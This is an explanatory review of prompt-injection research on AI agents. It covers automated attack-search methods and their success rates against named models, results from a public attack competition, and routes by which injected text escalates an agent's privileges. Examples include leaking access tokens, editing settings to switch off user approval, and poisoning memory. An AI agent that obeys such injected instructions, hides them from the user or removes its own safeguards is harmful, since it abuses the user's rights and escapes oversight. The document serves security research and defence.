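A_i, the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that text. Suppose one text in ten succeeds. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful text gets an advantage of +3 and each of the others gets about −0.33. Training then makes texts like the successful one more likely. If all ten fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker model learns nothing.

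Against a well-defended target, all the candidates may fail for a very long time. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) calls this the cold-start problem. Researchers have found three ways to give the attacker a form of partial success to learn from. Wen and colleagues trained against an easy target and a robust one together, while *Climbing the Hill* used a sequence of increasingly robust targets. Chen and colleagues had another model judge which of two failed texts had come closer to succeeding.

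With this help, RL-Hammer's attack success rate rose from near zero to 98% against GPT-4o, and reached 72% against GPT-5. Both results come from a benchmark where the agent has only two tools. Its attack texts also read like ordinary sentences. But the method has three weaknesses.

The trained attacker models tend to settle on one pattern and repeat it for every goal. Wen and colleagues tried rewarding variety, but the model mostly learned to score well on the variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant questions to the same attack. A developer who uses such a model to look for weaknesses may therefore generate many attacks that all reveal the same one.

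Attackers also transferred unevenly to models they had not been trained against. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1% against GPT-5 and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker trained against GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5, so even a smaller model from the same company can be a poor substitute for the target in training.

Training an attacker with reinforcement learning takes many queries, so comparisons with other methods depend on how many queries each method is allowed. When *AutoDojo* (2026) gave two reinforcement-learning attackers their full published training schedules, both improved against nearly every defence, although *AutoDojo*'s own attack remained the strongest against eight. Developers can manage this many queries more easily than criminals can. According to Kurakin and colleagues, GPT-Red, a system from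 2026, trains a reinforcement-learning attacker to make the defending model more robust.

### Teams of cooperating agents

In the newest family of methods, several agents search at once. In the system that Kurakin and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, each agent decides what to try next. It can test a candidate on the target, look at the best candidates so far, and exchange notes with the other agents. The agents also start with descriptions of approaches that worked in earlier searches. In PAIR, a failed line of revisions is lost, but here another agent can read about the failure and avoid repeating it.

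The scoring gives partial credit for choosing the right tool and for each correct argument. In the health-app example, the call with the wrong heart rate scores 0.82 out of 1. It still counts as a failure in the final results, but the agents can see that only one number is wrong. This largely solves the all-or-nothing problem if the attacker can see the target's tool calls, as researchers testing their own agent can. An outsider would usually need a copy of the agent to see them.

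Stronger attacker models found more attacks that worked, and cooperation did not make up for a weak model. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that the strongest model checked the shared scores more often and converged on promising ideas sooner. Previously successful approaches helped a weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the strongest.

| Family | Access to the target | Feedback | Main weaknesses |
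|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided substitution (GCG, 2023) | The weights | Probability of a chosen output | Slow; produces gibberish; works poorly on other model families |
| Search guided by a language model (PAIR and TAP, 2023) | Queries and replies | A judge's score | Depends on the quality of the attacker model and the judge |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning (RL-Hammer, 2025) | A very large number of queries | Success or failure | Learns nothing while every attempt fails; repeats one pattern |
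| Team of agents (2026) | Queries and visible tool calls | Partial credit for the tool and each argument | Needs a strong attacker model and many model runs |

### Comparing gradients and search on agents

Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG and TAP, both designed for jailbreaking, to tool-using agents and tested them on the same 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. The pairs combine five user tasks with four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four workplaces. The main targets were Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-5. They ran each search four times and tested every resulting text six times, so the success rates below are shares of attempts. The universal attacks came from a separate set of 18 pairs that left out the Travel workplace.

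| Method | Qwen3-4B, one text per pair | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, one text per pair | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| TAP, with GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

GPT-5's weights are not public, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 come from texts found on open models.

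With a frontier model as the attacker, TAP's universal attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time, against 24.1% for GCG's. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, TAP's rate fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's, so its advantage in finding universal attacks depended on having a frontier model write them. For single pairs, TAP beat GCG with either attacker, and each search took less time, about 0.6 hours against 1.5 for GCG. TAP did best on Slack, where about two thirds of its single-pair attempts succeeded, but universal GCG did at least as well as TAP on the Workspace tasks.

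GPT-5 resisted more than 95% of attempts, but the universal attacks still succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for attacks written for one pair. The two kinds had nearly the same success rate per attempt because the tailored attacks worked more reliably on the fewer pairs where they succeeded. Someone who can send the same message to thousands of agents may well prefer universal attacks.

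A better judge might have raised the success rates. On Qwen3-4B, the judge in these searches passed every attack that would have worked, but only 52% of the texts it passed succeeded. On GPT-5, only 29% did. Much of the search therefore went into texts that made the agent appear willing to act but did not get it to complete the action. Some attacker models also refused to help, and a few wrote injections that explicitly told the target not to trust them.

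### Why search works

Another test by Hofer and colleagues helps explain these results. They replaced the gradient's suggestions in GCG with randomly chosen tokens and left the rest of the program unchanged. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the original in about 25%. The test covered only two of the four workplaces and one model, Qwen3-4B, so it does not show that random choice is better. But if GCG's success depended mostly on gradients, removing them should have made the attack much less successful. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) also found that random local search can be highly effective for jailbreaking.

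The random version still scored every candidate and kept the best, which can make progress even when the candidates are poorly chosen. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, and replacing a whole token is a large change, so it is not too surprising that the gradient was of little use. Hofer and colleagues describe the loss as too irregular for such local information to help much.

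Better suggestions do help when they differ in meaning and not just in tokens. On Qwen3-4B, a text that claimed authority often worked at the first attempt. Such claims mostly failed against GPT-5, and the attacks that succeeded presented the unwanted action as part of the user's task. An attacker model can write a plausible pretext in one step, whereas a program that swaps single tokens would have to find one by chance. This probably also explains why the choice of attacker model matters so much. Writing one text that fits many situations is harder than writing one for a known situation, and replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker quadrupled the success of universal attacks on Qwen3-4B, but raised success on single pairs by only about a fifth.

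A planted text can also be short and fairly general because the agent's input already contains much of what the attack needs, including the tool descriptions. The text only has to steer the model towards using those tools. On Qwen3-4B, the universal TAP attacks remained almost as effective in the Travel workplace, which was not used in the search. On GPT-5, they worked on new combinations of tasks in the workplaces used in the search, but never in Travel.

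GPT-5 also often asked a clarifying question before acting, even when the injected text contained an instruction not to. This hindered attacks because the attacker cannot answer the question, and the user who sees it may notice that something is wrong.

In the same study, Hofer and colleagues found that attacks carry over poorly between model families. They took GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The attacks succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on three larger Qwen models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate reached 7.7% with the universal texts. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was nearly as vulnerable as the one with 32 billion.

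These were all GCG texts from a single small model, and readable attacks seem to transfer to other models more often. In Chao and colleagues' tests, 44% of the PAIR jailbreaks found on GPT-4 also worked on Gemini, while only 4% of the GCG strings found on Vicuna did. *Climbing the Hill* also reports that its attacker succeeded against models it hadn't been trained on. Plausible pretexts probably transfer better because they exploit a tendency all these models learn, to do what the text in front of them seems to require, whereas gibberish strings exploit peculiarities of one model's training.

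Attackers do best when they can search on the target itself. For a closed model, this means sending it many failed attacks, and Wen and colleagues note that the provider may detect these and ban the account. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can download it and search in private.

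## How often do current agents give way?

Two large studies from 2026 tested how often frontier agents follow injected instructions when attackers put in real effort. Hundreds of people competed to write the attacks in one study, while a team of AI agents searched for them in the other. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also publish attack success rates for their own models. The published figures range from 0% to 99%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

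### The public competition

Dziemian and colleagues held a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes on a website run by the security company Gray Swan. Frontier AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored it. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They saw the models only under random names, so they could not choose targets by reputation.

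The agent used ordinary tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. Each scenario began mid-conversation, with a gap in an email, file or web page for the contestant to fill. The attacker's goal was always related to what the agent was already doing. For example, if the user had asked for a bug fix, the goal might be to make the agent insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the program.

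Contestants also had to keep the attack hidden from the user. In most scenarios, a program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack failed unless every score was above 7. One criterion always required the reply to give no sign of the injection or the harmful action. Seven scenarios did not include the language model's check.

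The rule reflects how people use agents, since the log that would reveal an attack is usually too long to read. But it also lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its published rate is 8.5% because only about half of those attacks also passed the check on the reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, 24% of the attacks that led to the harmful action passed the check, and the published rate is 0.5%, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. When damage can't be reversed, as with a leaked password, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant than the published rate.

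Those two models had the highest and lowest rates of the 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 1.3% and the open-weight Kimi K2 4.8%. The differences look larger when measured by scenario. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four came from a trial round), and Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37.

General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, yet one gave way almost twice as often as the other. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more.

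They also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. This fits Hofer and colleagues' finding that attacks from one small open model rarely worked on frontier models. An attacker who wants a text that works on almost every model should search against the most robust one available. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

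### In what sense the rates are an upper bound

The contestants could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew the exact tool call and arguments they had to trigger. A real attacker who plants text on a web page usually knows none of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

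This is reasonable for the attacker's knowledge, but not for the attacker's skill. The 272,000 attempts include first drafts and beginners' efforts, and a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert's success rate per attempt would be higher. Attacks were also limited to a single turn, and an attacker who could respond to the agent's reply might do better.

To treat all models alike, the organisers also turned off extended reasoning, or "thinking", for 10 of the 13, which may have made the models look more vulnerable than they are in use. The only direct comparison was for Kimi K2, where 30% of the rerun attacks succeeded with thinking and 35% without.

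### A team of AI attackers

By autumn 2026, attacks from the competition rarely worked on the newest models. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the problem was solved or the attacks were just out of date. They built 100 new scenarios and had their team of cooperating agents search for a working injection in each.

The attacker's goal in each scenario is a harmless tool call from a field unrelated to the user's task, like the blood pressure entry the agent had to make while booking a tutoring session. Most benchmarks use plainly malicious goals. In those, a model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises theft, even if it would otherwise obey text in a tool result. A harmless goal removes that reason to refuse, so the test measures whether the model takes instructions from text that has no authority.

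One could object that the results may overstate the danger, because an agent that logs a false blood pressure might still refuse to empty a bank account. Kurakin and colleagues reply that steps which are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware. This shows that the test is relevant to security, but not how often attackers could get an agent through the whole sequence.

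Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario, and each could test up to 20 texts on the target, for a maximum of 320 queries. A model "resisted" a scenario if every text failed. The table shows the results against the strongest attacker, which used Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model from October 2026, for all sixteen agents.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, first 150 queries | Scenarios resisted, full budget |
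|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

Argon was much more robust than the others, but the attackers still found a working injection in about a third of its scenarios. The three open-weight models gave way almost every time, although they do well on general benchmarks. Anyone can download such a model and build an agent on it without the filters that a large provider might add.

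The results depended heavily on the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the attack with three weaker Gemini Flash models, none succeeded against Argon in any scenario within 150 queries. In further runs, some weaker attackers succeeded against it, but only in about 1% to 3% of scenarios. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted the attack in 79% of scenarios against the weakest attacker and 31% against the strongest. So an unchanged model's measured robustness can drop within a year because better attackers have come out.

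The agents of the strongest attacker in the table began with notes on approaches that had succeeded before, but even they could not add to these notes between scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues tested the effect of letting an attacker add notes, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target. An attacker that started with no notes and never kept any left 35% of scenarios unbroken after 150 queries. When the same attacker could record and reuse each success, it left 5% unbroken. They did not report this test for Argon, so Argon's figures of 87% and 66% may be too favourable if a real attacker learns as it goes.

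### One attempt and many

The competition counted successes per attempt, while Kurakin and colleagues counted scenarios in which at least one of many attempts worked. If attempts were independent, an attacker who succeeds at rate p per attempt would have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of at least one success in n attempts. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, that chance would be about 5% in 10 attempts and 53% in 150. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, it would be 59% in 10 attempts.

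The competition's own results show that this conversion is unreliable. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 per scenario. If attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, contestants would have had about an 80% chance of beating any given scenario. They would then have beaten about 30 of the 37, but they beat only 13. Contestants could choose their scenarios, so uneven effort probably explains some of the gap, but the successes were clearly concentrated in certain scenarios.

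Bunching happens because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack text works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. Its average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that at least one of ten tries will succeed in about 40% of scenarios. But at least one try will almost certainly succeed in the vulnerable scenario and every try will fail in the others, so the actual figure is about 10% of scenarios.

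The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, a single strong attack got through to Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts, fairly close to the measured figure, but 99% after a hundred. Some cases therefore seem to have been very hard to break however often the attacker tried.

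However, an attacker who learns from each failure should do better on later attempts than on earlier ones, and the results for Gemini 4 Argon show some sign of this. The attacking agents beat it in 13 scenarios with their first 150 queries. At the same pace, the remaining 170 queries would have added about 15 more, but they added 21. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect from agents that share notes.

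A success rate per attempt also reflects how hard it is to find an attack, and is a poor guide to how often an attack works once found. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found such a text, perhaps after hundreds of failures on their own copy of the agent, can send it to a victim with about an even chance of success, provided the victim's conversation resembles the one the attacker practised on.

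### Why published rates are hard to compare

Opus 4.5 has at least three published attack success rates: 0.5% of attempts in the competition, 2.5% of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, and 4.7% of single attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark. The rates differ mainly because the sets of attacks differ. The competition figure includes every failed draft, the rerun attacks had all already succeeded against at least one model, and the benchmark used attacks that The Decoder describes as "very strong".

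The environment an agent works in can matter even more. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. On a graphical interface, with extended thinking on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered that to 57.1%.

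Another source of confusion is that some tests include safeguards outside the model and others do not. Google says that Gemini in its office products may warn the user about a malicious message and leave it out of the answer. Kurakin and colleagues switched off all such defences for the Gemini models in their main tests. This was the right choice for learning about the models, but a Gmail user cannot infer from the results how likely an attack is to succeed.

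Results for Gemini 3.6 Flash show how much these choices can change the outcome. In the tests with harmless goals and no outside defences, it resisted in only 11% of scenarios when GLM-5.3 attacked it with a budget of 150 queries. Kurakin and colleagues also used GLM-5.3 to attack it in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with all of Google's defences on and a budget of 25 queries. It resisted in 74 of them (92.5%). The goals, defences and budget all differed between the two tests, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

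Repeating an earlier attack on a new model would make comparisons easier, but outsiders usually can't do it. Most researchers who develop adaptive attacks keep the code and the trained attacker models private, out of a legitimate concern about misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source adaptive attack they could reproduce, from Meta's testing framework Prompt Siren. It succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2 of the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, compared with 6 for their own method. A developer who tested a model only with the public attack would overestimate how well the model resists prompt injection.

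Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but only 95 successful attacks, all against Qwen and none effective on any closed model. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the British and American government institutes everything. This lets developers fix weaknesses without making the other attacks available to criminals. It also makes a good score on old competition attacks hard to interpret, because a model trained on those attacks will probably resist them better than new ones.

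### What the developers report

The table collects recent figures from the developers' own safety reports.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Recent Gemini models | Attacks carried over from the competition | under 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
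| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

Kurakin and colleagues cite the Gemini figure from Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. It is the clearest case of a low rate that depends on old attacks. Kurakin and colleagues' own agents beat Argon in 34% of scenarios, using attacks written specifically for it. The two tests also had different goals, but a company deciding how far to trust an agent should give more weight to the 34% result, since a determined attacker will not use only old attacks.

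OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of an automated attacker's queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. However, OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker of the same family, so the training resembled the test. The Gray Swan benchmark is a better check because its 1,810 attacks came from outside competitions. On that benchmark, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards on.

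In a further test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task that led them to a simulated message board, where posts urged them to take actions such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not measure how often it happens in everyday use. But the result shows that a model that resists the great majority of ordinary injections can still have a serious weakness in a situation that the usual tests leave out.

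On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's attack success rate is lower than OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This may not mean that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra, because Gray Swan adds attacks from new competitions over time, and the two companies may have used different sets of attacks or different safeguards. Opus 5 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a November upgrade to the company's most capable line.

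The 0% for browser agents is also consistent with a true rate above zero. If all 129 scenarios were independent and equally hard, a true rate of about 2% would still produce no successes in roughly 7% of such tests. Even a much larger test would cover only the kinds of attack its designers had thought of. The result is still remarkable, given that OpenAI had said, according to The Decoder, that this kind of attack might never be fully solved. It probably means that simple injections on web pages now rarely work against this model in Anthropic's own browser software.

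Outside tests still find successful attacks on the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether an attacker can steal data or install ransomware. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model than Argon. The company sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such failures, but one working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune. Long tasks also give an attacker more places to plant text than the short scenarios in most benchmarks.

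## How does an injected instruction gain greater privileges?

Anyone can email a company's accounts department, but that does not give them the right to read the company's other mail, see its bank balance or pay an invoice. If a clerk there uses an agent to sort the inbox, however, the email reaches a program that may have all of those rights. A successful injection is privilege escalation because it lets the sender do things through the agent that their own access rights do not allow.

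In older forms of privilege escalation, the attacker usually exploits a bug, such as one that lets an ordinary user of a shared computer act as its administrator. An injection needs no such bug because the clerk has already given the agent its rights. Every program outside the model may work exactly as its developers intended. The attacker's gain depends on what the agent may do that the attacker may not. An agent that reads strangers' mail but can only sort it into folders is of little use to an attacker.

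### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

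Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could write output only to the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send it elsewhere. It could block user output to the compiler's own directory, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could check for the billing file by name, but other files were also sensitive, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

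Hardy argued that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a way for a program to switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having access to that file.

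An agent with access to a mailbox has the same problem as the compiler, but it is harder to solve. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler wrote the statistics and which part wrote the user's output, so they could give each part the right authority. In an agent, the same model generates every tool call, and no separate code handles the text of a stranger's email.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends adapting Hardy's solution to agents by replacing unrestricted tool access with narrow capabilities that define which actions the model may take. This limits the damage only if ordinary software decides which capabilities the model gets for each task. If the model has one capability for a draft report and another for the payroll file, an injection can still make it use the wrong one.

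The services an agent connects to can't catch the misuse either. Suppose an injection makes the agent email the user's bank statements to a stranger. The mail server checks that the agent's login is valid, that it belongs to the user and that the user may send mail. All three checks pass, so the server sends the message and records the user as the sender.

Some researchers use "confused deputy" more narrowly. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve it for cases in which the user lacks the authority. In their example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the agent may, because it also does administrative work. If R is the set of permissions, the attack occurs when

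(user, database) ∉ R but (agent, database) ∈ R

In an indirect injection, by contrast, the user often has the right to do what the agent does, but the attacker does not. Running the agent with the employee's own rights would prevent the salary leak, but it would not protect the clerk whose agent reads a hostile email, because the attacker wants to use the clerk's own rights.

### Using the user's rights

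When an injection uses only the rights the user gave the agent, the system has failed to separate access to a tool from permission to make a particular call. An agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, but it does not need to be able to pay any amount to any account.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of three agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks whether the agent is allowed to use the values in a call, such as the amount or destination of a payment. Checking the format of these values does not help, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a supplier's. The toolkits leave this check to the developer by design, so its absence is not a bug in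 the usual sense. But a developer who relies on the defaults lets the model make payments without a separate check that the amount and destination are allowed.

Ordinary software can check the model's tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate sits between the model and the tools and compares each call with a policy written by the operator. It refuses a call if the policy does not list the tool, if the operator has not approved a restricted value, if a payment exceeds a ceiling, or if the check itself fails. The policy must be stored where the model cannot change it, directly or indirectly. Otherwise, an injection that changes the account number in a payment could also add that number to the approved list.

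In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, while ScopeGate blocked the same call. Mellafe Zuvic then gave an attacker model 40 rounds to get past ScopeGate, telling it the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and none succeeded. But even a simple check needs testing, since an earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was not a number.

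These were small tests by one researcher, with no real money involved. They also suit a merchant whose correct account the operator knows in advance. A company that pays new suppliers every week would have to keep extending the approved list, and a fraudster could try to get onto it with a convincing invoice. Still, such a check may matter most for companies that run cheaper models. In a related test, when the injection presented an unauthorised call as part of the user's task, the 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

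An approved list is one possible standard for judging a call. The user's rights are too generous a standard, since the user may be perfectly entitled to pay the attacker. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use the user's task instead. If T_q is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a request q, an agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action τ for which

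τ ∉ T_q

An action includes the arguments of the tool call, so sending a payment meant for a plumber to an attacker's account is an escalation, even though the user has the right to pay anyone.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a list of T_q in advance. An agent asked to "sort out the plumber's bill" may or may not need to search old mail or look at the calendar. Their defence, SEAgent, therefore uses rules about kinds of tool. For example, one rule blocks tools that make important changes if the agent has already read unfiltered content from outside. SEAgent allows a call when no rule matches, whereas ScopeGate refuses anything its policy doesn't list. SEAgent's approach interrupts fewer legitimate tasks but depends on the people who write the rules having foreseen the attack.

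It can be hard to decide what a task permits. Siu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe, where the recipe's web page specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. They call it a violation if the agent complies, because only the user should choose the payment method. But their formal condition would allow the purchase, because it permits an instruction from an outside source whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, and they grant that this purchase does.

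### Combining harmless tools

An injection can also leak data by combining tools that are harmless on their own. If one tool can only read the user's files and another can only fetch web pages, an agent with both can read a secret and include it in the address of a page it requests. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, notes that each tool in such a chain may comply fully with security policy. Ji and colleagues describe a similar problem on Android phones, where an app that can read passwords may pass them to another app with internet access.

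GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a vulnerability from 2025 that a GitHub researcher found in the Copilot agent for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The editor asked the user to approve sensitive tool calls, but to avoid constant interruptions, it let the agent read files and fetch pages from trusted addresses without asking. The check for trusted addresses was faulty, and another tool, meant for previewing websites under development, could open outside sites without approval. As a result, text in a public GitHub issue could make the agent read the user's GitHub access token and send it to an outside server. After the fix, both tools ask the user before opening a new address.

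That repair adds a check at the point where data leaves. The editor still does not detect whether a request contains a secret, so the user has to judge from the address. This form of escalation lacks a boundary between data and destinations, because no software tracks the secret after the first tool has read it.

To restore that boundary, software can attach a label to each piece of data and carry it along from call to call. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which proposes such a system, reduces this kind of attack to whether a call carries data to a destination not cleared for it. Siu and colleagues write the rule as a condition on every source s of the data in a call and every destination s′:

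(s, s′) ∈ R

For instance, the user's bank statements may go to the user's accountant but not to a stranger. A model can summarise a statement or translate it into French, so to keep the label reliable, the software has to assume that anything the model writes after reading the statement may contain part of it.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a cruder control that doesn't require labels. Meta advises developers to allow an agent at most two of three things in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The agent in VS Code had all three. A developer could have withheld the token while the agent worked on issues filed by strangers, but would then have had to do by hand whatever required the token.

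### Changing the agent's settings or memory

An agent may be able to edit the files that determine what it is allowed to do. If so, an injected instruction can make the agent remove its own restrictions and then take the actions they blocked. The attack is possible because the system doesn't separate these files from the ones the agent works on.

GitHub's researcher and at least two others, Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier, reported this flaw in VS Code in 2025. The editor showed the user every change the agent made and asked whether to keep or undo it, but it had already saved the change to disk. Changes to the editor's own settings took effect immediately, and one setting turned off the requirement for the user to approve tool calls. An injection could therefore turn off that requirement and run commands on the user's computer before the user could object.

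MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) records Rehberger's finding as CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft rated its severity 7.8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, a related product. According to the rating, an attacker needs no privileges beforehand, but the user has to take some action. When the record came out in August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. In VS Code, the developers stopped the agent from editing files outside the user's project. They also began testing a version that requires confirmation before the agent changes a sensitive file, such as a settings file. Previously, the user chose whether to keep or undo a change after it had taken effect.

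Stored memory similarly lets an attacker influence the agent's later behaviour. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that planted text can persist. It may remain in a collection that the agent searches, such as a mailbox, and take effect again whenever a search retrieves it. It may also enter the memory that the application loads into every conversation, where it can influence all of them until someone removes it. Deleting an email does not remove a memory that the agent has already made from it.

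A planted memory can also gain privileges when the agent loads it in a session with more access. The agent may read a hostile page in a session where it can do little, save a note from it, and load that note in a later session where it can send money. Siu and colleagues describe a related failure that needs no attacker. A coding agent sees an administrator's password while debugging, remembers it, and uses it four days later for an unrelated job on the live system. Benchmarks that reset the agent's memory between tasks cannot detect this kind of failure.

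Memory lacks a boundary between sessions. A system can address this by recording each entry's source and applying the rules for that source whenever the entry returns. SEAgent clears the agent's context after each user request. If a later request needs something from an earlier one, SEAgent restores the original entry together with its source, so the rules that applied to a stranger's email still apply when the agent recalls it.

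### Passing instructions to a more privileged agent

An agent that follows an injected instruction but lacks the tool to carry it out may be able to pass the task to another agent. AppOmni, a security software company, tested this in Now Assist, a set of agents that ServiceNow's customers use for work such as handling IT support tickets. By default, agents available in the same place could find one another and pass on tasks, and each ran with the rights of the person who had started the interaction.

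AppOmni tested attacks on ServiceNow's agents, all with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. In one, a user who could create tickets but not read other people's put an injection in a ticket. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, that agent called a second one with the tools to read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. In others, an agent gave such a user the administrator's role.

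ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that this behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni's Aaron Costello said that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but a result of default settings (The Hacker News, 2025), so fixing it is up to each customer. AppOmni recommends requiring a person to approve each use of a tool that changes records or sends email, and dividing agents into small teams so that an agent that only reads tickets cannot recruit one that can alter them.

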